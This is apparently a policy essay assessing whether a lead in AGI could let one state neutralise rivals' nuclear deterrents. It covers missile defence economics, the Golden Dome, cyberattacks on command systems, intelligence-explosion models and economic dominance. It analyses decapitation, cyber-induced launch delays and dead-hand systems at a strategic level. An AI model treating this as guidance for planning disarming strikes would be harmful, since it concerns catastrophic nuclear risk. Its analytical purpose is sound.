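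As with the first strike, a shared fault would upset these figures: four interceptors that rely on the same wrong track will all miss.

A first strike would leave the defence fewer warheads to stop, perhaps very few. But if one submarine survived, so would all the weapons on it. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) gives the example of one Russian submarine that launches 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If the defence fired four interceptors at each object, it would need 400, or 4,400 if each warhead came with ten convincing decoys.

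### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an additional weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralize it. Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, gives an example in the newsletter AI Frontiers in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, so the attacker can build more missiles than a defender with a similar budget can stop.

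Pimpale argues that an AI lead could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they are built to stop. Much of the price of military hardware goes to engineers, analysts, managers and compliance staff, and AI could do most of their work. If an interceptor then cost the leader $100,000 while a missile still cost the rival $1 million, the leader could afford more interceptors than the rival could afford missiles.

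The illustration assumes one shot per missile and no decoys. The table below shows what the defence would pay to stop a $1 million missile carrying one warhead under assumptions less favourable to it.

| Price of an interceptor | One shot | Four shots | Four shots at a warhead and ten decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $440 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4.4 million |

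So even if interceptors became a hundred times cheaper, the defence would still pay more than four times as much as its rival, assuming decoys cost almost nothing. Interceptors would have to cost less than $23,000 each for the defence to break even. Recognising decoys better would help far more than another small price cut. If AI could rule out nine of the ten decoys without dismissing a real warhead, the defence's bill would fall from $4.4 million to $800,000, making it the cheaper side again. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on AI solving a sensing problem as well as a labour problem.

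The evidence for the fall in price comes partly from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent on overheads such as administration, sales and legal work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing what they sell, including technicians, materials, purchased components and some engineers.

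These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale needs. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, the two companies would still have to pay for production, which makes up the remaining 31 to 51 percent of their costs, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production cost to achieve a tenfold fall, and about 97 or 98 percent of it to achieve the hundredfold fall in the illustration.

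Pimpale answers that components are expensive for the same reason as rockets. A star tracker, used to work out which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. This is a good argument that satellites could become much cheaper, but some of the saving would come from making more of them, which does not require AGI. The company accounts are also a poor guide to mass production. A young rocket company's research spending in a given year goes largely towards rockets it has not yet sold, whereas a factory that makes ten thousand interceptors spends most of its money on making them.

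Pimpale also cites a 2021 index that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index measures how relevant AI is to an industry's work, not how much cheaper AI would make its products.

Testing and manufacturing would also limit how quickly a state with AGI could build a missile defence. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) reports that the US Congressional Budget Office thinks the timing of a national missile defence depends on whether industry can make enough interceptors and radars, especially the types used up or destroyed in the Iran war. Robots might eventually ease that shortage, though Pimpale's forecast does not rely on them.

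The rival's costs would probably fall too. Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available AI models that are several years behind the best, but in the mid-2030s such models might still be excellent at missile engineering.

### Interceptors in space and the Golden Dome

Destroying a missile in its boost phase would stop several warheads with one hit, before the missile releases its decoys. Interceptors on land or at sea are usually too far away to do this, so the United States is exploring interceptors in orbit. These cannot stay above one place, so most are out of range at any moment, and a defence needs a huge number to keep a few within reach.

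In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, which he soon named the Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities in his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60 percent going to interceptors in space. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, the budget office assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, enough to engage 10 intercontinental missiles launched almost simultaneously. The satellites would have to orbit so low that the atmosphere would drag them down, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 every year.

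Even at that cost, such a system would not be "an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the Congressional Budget Office, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

The Pentagon's own figure is $185 billion over ten years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the budget office is costing a different system from the one he is building, but the Pentagon has refused the office's requests for briefings. Part of the difference became clearer in September 2026, when Guetlein described a more modest first goal. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences to protect against an attack on the country's leaders or a strike by a "rogue nation".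 A second stage, due by 2035, will add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers. If a laser could destroy missiles one after another, the defender would not need more interceptors for every missile an attacker added, but no state has deployed a laser that can do this to intercontinental missiles.

Guetlein told Congress in April that the final design might not include interceptors in space (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026). Twelve contractors are competing to develop them. In August, Guetlein announced that all twelve had passed the first round of ground tests, but CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says that officials have since dropped five companies from parts of the competition because they did not perform well enough. One of the five is Firefly,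 whose accounts Pimpale uses to estimate how cheap such hardware could become. Flight tests begin in 2027.

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme's deputy director says all of its funding is under contract. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget procedure and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators called this a threat to the programme's success and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead.

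Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a system that could defeat a major Russian or Chinese missile attack in the foreseeable future. They argue that even a limited attack could require a defence to stop a dozen or more missiles and tens of warheads with sophisticated countermeasures. They also led the American Physical Society study, so the two assessments are not independent. The study estimated that stopping four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles, which burn faster and leave less time to intercept them, would take about 40,000.

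Given those numbers, defence against a whole arsenal looks hopeless, but defence against what remains of one looks less so. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By the physicists' ratio for solid-fuel missiles, that many could engage about 25 missiles launched together, and by the budget office's ratio about 130. Either would be enough to engage the 16 missiles on one Russian submarine. At $22 million each, the satellites would cost $2.2 trillion, plus $440 billion a year for replacements. If AI made them ten times cheaper, as Pimpale predicts for military hardware in general, they would cost $220 billion, plus $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford.

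A leader with such a constellation might reasonably hope to stop the missiles that a first strike had missed, but only if the strike had been very good, because two or three surviving submarines firing together could exceed the lower figure. The constellation would also be easy to see from the ground for years before it was complete. By the budget office's ratio, each extra missile that a rival could launch at the same moment would require another 780 satellites. Even at a tenth of the present price, those would cost $1.7 billion, far more than a missile.

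The American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start reacting to it straight away. Russian and Chinese planners have to consider how the Golden Dome would perform after an American first strike, when it might face a dozen missiles instead of hundreds. They could therefore worry a great deal about a system that is useless against their full arsenals.

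### Going around the defence

A state that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver warheads in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a self-steering, nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. The American Physical Society lists short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, cruise missiles, and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit and so can approach from an unexpected direction. Winter-Levy adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields.

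The Golden Dome's stated targets include cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, but not torpedoes or a bomb in a warehouse. Navies, border guards and intelligence services would have to stop those, since interceptors in orbit cannot.

These weapons have drawbacks as a deterrent. At 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would take about two days to cross 5,000 kilometres of ocean, and the leader could use that time to hunt for the torpedo with the underwater sensors it had built to find submarines. Poseidon can also reach only targets near the sea. A smuggled bomb is outside its government's direct control, and if the other side found it in peacetime, the discovery might start a war.

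But retaliation does not have to be fast to deter. A leader who expects to lose New York in a few days has almost as much reason for restraint as one who expects to lose it within half an hour. These weapons also do not require AI as good as the leading state's.

### What a command system consists of

The first stage of the Golden Dome is partly a defence against decapitation, which means killing or isolating a country's leaders so that nobody can order a nuclear response. A state leading in AI might try to decapitate its rivals. If the order to retaliate never arrived, the number of surviving weapons would matter less.

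Nuclear command and control consists of many systems, so an attacker could not disable it by switching off a single machine. The American version has more than 150 separate systems, as Nikita Lalwani explains in the 80,000 Hours interview. They include satellites and radars that warn of an attack, detectors for nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and the communications that link civilian leaders to the forces. People use them to track their own weapons, judge whether an attack is real, consult each other, decide how to respond, and pass on the decision.

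States protect their command systems mainly with backups that work differently. If one radio link fails, another uses a different frequency or different software, and some equipment may not be digital. A few command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon. AI would not help much against these bunkers, because an attacker may already know where they are and still be unable to destroy them. But it could make mobile command posts on land or in the air easier to find, and make weapons against early-warning satellites more effective.

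### Why cyberattack is so hard to judge

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, but also the most uncertain. Outsiders can estimate how loud a submarine is or how hardened a silo is, but they cannot inspect the software in a nuclear command network. These networks almost certainly contain flaws, but nobody outside a few secret organizations knows how serious the flaws are or whether a rival has already found them.

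Recent progress in AI makes this route more plausible. Pimpale points to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that has shown it can find software vulnerabilities. He still thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack early-warning systems outright, but expects that AI could help confuse them, delay a response, or make officials trust their information less.

An AI that can find flaws in software may still be unable to disable a secret network at a chosen minute. An attacker would first have to gain access to the network's code, which the owner already has and can search for the same flaws with AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the US Defense Department was already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems, though nuclear uses of AI were not a priority for the department. A state far behind in AI would have weaker tools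 for finding flaws, and old military systems can be slow to repair even when the owner knows what is wrong. An attacker with a large lead in AI could therefore have the advantage, but no public evidence establishes that it does.

An attacker could not safely rehearse this part of its plan on the real network either, because a rival that discovered an intruder in its nuclear command system might conclude that a first strike had begun. The intruder might also have to stay hidden for months or years, and a routine upgrade in that time could shut it out without the attacker realizing.

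### Delay and its limits

Even a successful attack on command and control would probably have only a temporary effect. Technicians would restart systems, officers would switch to other links, and aircraft or couriers could carry messages. The attacker would need to destroy the weapons before command was restored.

A short delay might be enough to stop missiles in silos from being used to retaliate. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response, while missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in less than 10. The attacker would already be ahead, and a few minutes of confusion would add a margin of safety. Cyberattack is most dangerous when used to cause this delay, because it could remove the main protection silos still have, the option to launch before they are hit.

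Disrupting communications is less useful against submarines at sea, which can stay on patrol for months. An attacker that cut a submarine's communications for an hour, or even a week, would gain nothing unless it also found and sank the submarine in that time.

Some states have also prepared for the permanent loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, and an attacker could kill the entire British government and cut every cable and radio link without removing those orders. The attacker also could not safely assume that the letter tells the commander to hold fire, because its contents are secret.

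The Soviet Union built a system for the same purpose, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand. According to Winter-Levy, it would retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national command. Accounts differ on whether a human crew had to take the final step. Either way, an attacker could not have counted on preventing retaliation by killing the leaders in Moscow.

Perimeter has weaknesses that the British letters do not share. It depends on sensors and communications that an attacker might disable, and can launch only missiles that have survived. A letter in a safe has no network connection, but it requires a submarine, a working crew and a commander willing to act on it, perhaps after days of silence and with very little information. An attack that isolated the submarine without destroying Britain could lead the commander to open the letter by mistake.

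An attacker that wants to prevent retaliation by cutting communications has to consider what each crew would do if it heard nothing. A crew that fires only on a fresh order would not launch while communications were down, but a crew with standing instructions could launch because it had lost contact.

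## Would the AI lead last long enough, and could rivals adapt in time?

Even if AGI could eventually expose a rival's submarines and stop its missiles, the rival might change its forces first. The leader has to build and deploy a disarming capability before its rivals notice the danger and adapt, or catch up in AI and use their own systems for defence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states respond.

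Suppose the leader needs four years to use AGI to develop the ability to disarm a rival, and the rival needs two years to protect its forces once it sees the threat. If the rival notices after one year, it finishes a year before the leader. If it notices after three, the leader can strike while the new defences are half built. The rival could also be ready in time if it built its own AGI six months after the leader and spent two years using it to design better decoys and quieter submarines.

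A rival can also start adapting before anyone has AGI. China is expanding its arsenal, and each new warhead it manages to hide will make a later strike harder.

### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn of "windows of vulnerability", periods when one state has pulled ahead and its rivals have not yet adapted. A window could open if AI improved very suddenly or if a rival's bureaucracy was slow, as the Soviet Union's was in protecting its submarines during the Cold War.

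How long a window lasts depends partly on whether rivals can see what the leader is doing. If an intelligence agency used AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already had, other states might not notice any change. But Winter-Levy notes that rivals would see a leader covering the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would probably have more time to respond.

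Better analysis is easier to hide than new hardware and so harder to counter, but it also achieves less. It would help most against missile trucks, because satellites already photograph the roads they use. It would help much less against a submarine that no sensor has picked up, and it would not put new interceptors in orbit. North Korea has no nuclear-powered missile submarines, so an attacker might conceivably disarm it with better analysis and existing weapons. The attacker would also need the visible hardware to disarm Russia or China.

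### How far ahead is the leader today?

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The gap is smaller in some recent comparisons. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

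The gap is larger in cyber operations, which matter more for an attack on nuclear command systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models four months behind overall in May 2026, but six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October. In July, the British and American government testing institutes compared an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the best American models. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

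The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

These estimates suggest a lead of roughly three to ten months, well short of the couple of years that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. The argument for a nuclear monopoly therefore currently depends on his other suggestion, that months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

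For Russia, which has the largest arsenal, the gap between open and closed models matters most, because Russia can download Chinese models. That gap is now about three months, far less than the several years Pimpale expects in the mid-2030s, but running such a model is harder than downloading it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips, and a large research effort would need to run many copies at once.

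### Copying and theft

The gap stays small partly because followers learn from the leader. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that this focus on distillation misses another method, in which followers buy training tasks and datasets at a steep discount after leading American laboratories have paid very high prices for them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories in such ways.

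A government that expected AGI to disarm its rivals would have little reason to sell them access. If it kept the system secret, rivals could not distil it, and by ChinaTalk's figures the lead might double to just over a year. Abilities that the public cannot use may already be harder to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so provide fewer answers to learn from.

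Theft could erase the lead much faster. A spy who copied the finished system would give the rival AGI at once, though the rival would still need chips to run it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If both countries ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States would have about 16 AI engineers for every Chinese one. China would struggle to win a research race, but it might still have enough AI engineers to search its own networks for flaws and design better decoys.

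### What the gaps leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a secret government project could be further ahead. The tests also measure skill at tasks such as programming, not how long a country would take to build 10,000 underwater drones.

Each month of an AI lead may also represent more progress than it used to. When Kimi K3 came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now."

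Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough, even for less drastic purposes. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. None had a clear answer.

### Could an intelligence explosion stretch a short lead?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers how feedback through software, chip design and chip production could drive an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this work and warns that such an explosion could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Better software would matter most for a state with a short lead, because it could run in existing data centres. Producing more chips requires new factories,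 which are slow to build and easy to see.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that AI self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The mathematics shows how. A common model says that an AI system's capability, *A*, grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and a follower on the same path always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If *r* is greater than 1, the curve rises towards infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, but the model could fit well until some limit intervened.

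Suppose *r* is 2 and the follower stays six months behind on the same curve. The leader's capability advantage still grows as the critical date approaches. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower two years before that date, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before.

Whether *r* is greater than 1 depends on two opposing effects. Adding researchers speeds up progress, though some of them duplicate each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, Ord's version of the model gives *r* = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives an *r* of 1.2 and explosive growth, while a β of 0.8 gives an *r* of 0.8 and growth that is slower than exponential.

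Ord adds a constraint that this model leaves out, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. However large the improvements become, the curve cannot shoot up to infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A leader that needs one month to design, train and test a new system can produce six generations in six months, but one that needs three months can produce only two. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but Ord expects this to end when the loop cannot get any shorter.

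Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys other sceptics' arguments, including David Thorstad's view that the case for an explosion often relies on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. Another objection is that computing power could be a bottleneck, because a laboratory with a million AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but would still need chips to test them.

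AI already helps write the code for new AI systems, and so far this has not produced a runaway leader. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But this is only weak evidence about a future intelligence explosion, because today's followers can learn from the models that American companies release, and they could not learn this way from a model that a government kept secret.

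### From five years of research to a working weapon

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At ten times the normal speed, a state with a six-month lead would complete five years' worth of ordinary research before its rival had AGI. The rival would complete six months' worth in that time, so the leader would be four and a half years ahead. If both sides then worked at the same speed, the leader would keep that advantage.

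But research is only one stage of making a weapon. The figures below are invented to show what happens if the other stages speed up less.

| Stage | Time at normal speed | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 5 years | 10 times | 6 months |
| Testing | 3 years | 3 times | 12 months |
| Building factories and producing the hardware | 6 years | 3 times | 24 months |
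| Deployment and training | 2 years | 2 times | 12 months |
| Total | 16 years | 3.6 times | 54 months |

The programme still takes four and a half years, nine times as long as the original lead. Even if research took no time, the programme would take four years. To finish before its rival had AGI, the leader would have to speed up the whole programme 32 times. It might not have to finish that early, since its designs would still be better than the rival's. But the rival would have AGI for the last four years of the programme and could use it to defend itself.

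The strongest objection to the table is that the programme could be much shorter if its stages overlapped, accurate simulations replaced many tests, and robots built the factories. Simulation would help least with the parts of the attack that depend on a rival's secrets, such as its decoys and command networks. Using robots to build the factories would save the most time, but rivals would see the construction.

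Military organizations would also cause delays. Winter-Levy expects them to take much longer to test a new capability, rewrite plans and retrain staff than AI takes to make a breakthrough, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Winter-Levy considers the length of this delay unknowable and expects it to vary a great deal between states and leaders. A frightened government might accept far less testing than usual.

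The quickest plan would need no new factories. The leader could use AI to analyse its existing intelligence, break into its rival's command network, and attack with missiles it already has. The plan might conceivably be ready within months, before the rival noticed anything. But it would be extremely risky against Russia. It would rely on cyberattack, whose effects are the hardest to predict, and the attacker would have no drones to follow submarines and too few interceptors to stop the missiles that survived.

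### How threatened states could respond

A threatened government might not know how long it had to adapt. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. A rival could miss a real breakthrough, or take dangerous precautions against one that had not happened.

**Rivals could field more weapons and spread them out.** If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each hidden weapon, a defender that doubles its hidden weapons from 108 to 216 cuts the chance of losing them all from 34 percent to 11 percent. Building that many new launchers and warheads takes years, but a state can send its existing missile trucks out of their garrisons within days. It gains most if it uses different kinds of launchers and hiding places, because one discovery is then less likely to expose them all.

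The accident risk is fairly modest in peacetime. More trucks on the road mean more chances of a crash or theft, particularly if they drive faster to avoid detection. The danger is greater in a crisis, when an enemy could mistake trucks leaving their garrisons for preparations to attack. A larger arsenal is also expensive and gives the other side a reason to build more weapons.

Under a **launch-on-warning** policy, a government fires its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead explodes. A state with missiles on alert and working sensors can adopt this policy almost immediately to avoid losing the missiles in its silos, though missiles from nearby submarines might still arrive before it can launch.

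The policy is dangerous because sensors are sometimes wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which investigators later traced to sunlight reflecting off clouds. A state that feared a disarming strike would leave its officers less time to question a warning. If the leading state was also tampering with the warning network, it might accidentally set off a false alarm and cause the launch it was trying to prevent.

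Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country worried about assassination by AI-guided drones could let more people order a nuclear launch, so that killing the leader would no longer prevent retaliation. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can give that order. The change needs little new hardware, although some countries would have to give their commanders the codes or equipment to launch.

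Each additional person could also launch by mistake or without good reason. Suppose a country gives 50 commanders this power, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it each year. The chance of an unwanted launch is about 0.5 percent a year, or 14 percent over 30 years. If a government thought an accidental war and a disarming strike equally bad, it should accept this risk only if delegation lowered the yearly chance of a disarming strike by more than half a percentage point. It could reduce the risk by requiring two officers to agree, or by letting commanders launch only after losing contact with the capital.

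**Automatic retaliation.** Goldstein and Salib describe a "dead hand" that would launch unless it received a coded message at regular intervals, so a cyberattack that cut its communications would trigger a launch rather than prevent one. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

This is probably the most dangerous response, because a power cut or a lost code could trigger it just as the destruction of the government would. It might also fail against the opponent it was meant to deter, since a state with much better AI might steal the codes and keep sending the all-clear while it attacked. If an AI system decided whether an attack had taken place, the opponent could try to deceive that system. A dead hand also deters only if the other side knows about it, so its owner would have to reveal that it existed but keep secret how it worked.

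The most extreme measure Goldstein and Salib discuss is a threat to detonate a large, hidden stockpile in a remote place. They argue that enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker wherever it was. Missile defence could not stop this, because the weapons would not need to be launched.

The threat is weaker than it sounds. Climate models of nuclear winter depend mainly on smoke from burning cities, and a stockpile detonated in a desert or under Arctic ice would set fire to very little. It would produce a lot of radioactive fallout, but much of that would land on the country that set it off or on its neighbours. A single store would also give an attacker one target instead of hundreds. To threaten the world's climate, a government would probably have to keep the bombs near cities, most likely its own. An accident there could kill millions of its own people,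 and a rival might doubt that the government would ever set the bombs off deliberately unless it already expected to be destroyed.

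## Could the leader dominate while rivals keep their nuclear weapons?

If threatened states adapt in time, the leader will face rivals whose nuclear arsenals still work. It might dominate them anyway by growing much richer, winning conventional wars, breaking into computer networks or swaying public opinion abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this subnuclear dominance. One of its examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure.

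Economic strength may matter more than any such weapon. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, for example, began as an aid to commercial navigation, but it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. AGI could have a larger effect, because the size of a state's workforce would depend on how many chips it had as well as how many people.

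### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Forethought models such growth as

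*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. In this model, an economy twice as large as its rival grows twice as fast, so the gap keeps widening. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought acknowledges.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output and could not outgrow the other 75 percent if the rest of the world traded freely. It would first need to produce more than half. Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise its share that far, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to about 73 percent. The comparison is loose, because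 Britain started with a small share and so had much more room to grow. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could start pulling away sooner than a single country.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to serve them. If an American AI taught a German factory to build better robots, German engineers could take the robots apart and copy them. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many profitable sales and accept slower growth at home for a while. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably do so, but only through a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that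 people leak and spy at human speed, so they would fall behind an economy that AI was speeding up. This is a good argument against relying on human spies, but a rival with its own AGI could copy much faster.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, simulates a race between two blocs. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months and can then spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and grow faster still. The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds. Even with a three-month head start, this happens in 39 to 46 percent of runs. In 20 to 24 percent, the early lead fades.

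These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma had to guess many of the inputs. One input determines whether a lead in AI technology shrinks or compounds, and each run draws it at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Positive values make the lead compound, so about 62 percent of runs assume that it does, and those runs produce 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The simulation helps show how an intelligence explosion would affect two economies, but it provides little evidence that one will happen.

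A hundredfold gap would require growth that no large economy has sustained. If the leader and its rival started with economies of equal size, and the leader grew by 30 percent a year while the rival grew by 3 percent, the leader's economy would be about 10 times as large after 10 years and 105 times as large after 20. In a more modest RAND model of 2025 to 2045, AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If only the leader gained this, its economy would be about twice as large as its rival's after 20 years, which would be a great advantage but far short of world domination.

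### Why the stronger side may not get its way

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's population. A nuclear-armed state can lose every battle and still destroy its opponent's cities. Fearon, who takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, therefore compares nuclear crises to auctions and earlier conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches. A strong wrestler can throw a weaker one who cares more about winning. In a nuclear crisis, each side "bids" by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to go further wins.

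A simple calculation shows why wealth helps so little in such an auction. Suppose a government gains *V* if it stands firm and the other side backs down, loses *C* if the dispute becomes a nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down itself. It should stand firm only while the chance of war is below *V*/(*V* + *C*). Suppose *C* is 100 for both sides. If the leader values overthrowing its rival's government at 2, it should give up once the risk passes 2 percent, while a rival government that values its own survival at 50 should hold out until the risk reaches 33 percent.

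This formula does not include the size of the leader's economy. Growth could even make the leader more cautious, since a richer country has more to lose. To bid as high as its rival, the leader would have to want its goal 25 times as much as it does now, or reduce its own losses in a nuclear war by 96 percent.

Real governments cannot be sure how much their rivals value what is at stake, and they have good reason to exaggerate how much they value it themselves. The leader might think its rival was bluffing, push too far and cause a war that both wanted to avoid. A reckless government might also run a greater risk of war than a cautious one that cared more about the outcome, and so prevail.

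Nuclear weapons also limit what the leader could achieve through economic and cyber pressure. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states have had very little success using sanctions, cyber operations or information campaigns to coerce nuclear-armed opponents on issues those opponents care about. A more powerful cyberweapon might do better, but it would also be more dangerous to use. If an attack cut off a country's electricity for months, many people would die, and the government might think its survival was at stake. Its threat of nuclear retaliation would then be much more credible than the same threat made over stolen data.

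Influence campaigns are harder to deter. Fearon worries that AGI could help even small groups spread distrust until a society struggles to act together. The harm would build gradually, and the victim might not know who was responsible, so it would not be clear when to make a nuclear threat or against whom. But weakening a rival's politics is much easier than controlling what its government does next. If a campaign brought down a cautious president, a reckless successor could take charge of the arsenal.

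### North Korea as a test

North Korea faces far stronger opponents. By Fearon's figures, it has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic strength, which is ten times the gap Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance. Yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks these weapons protect the country from invasion even without a powerful ally.

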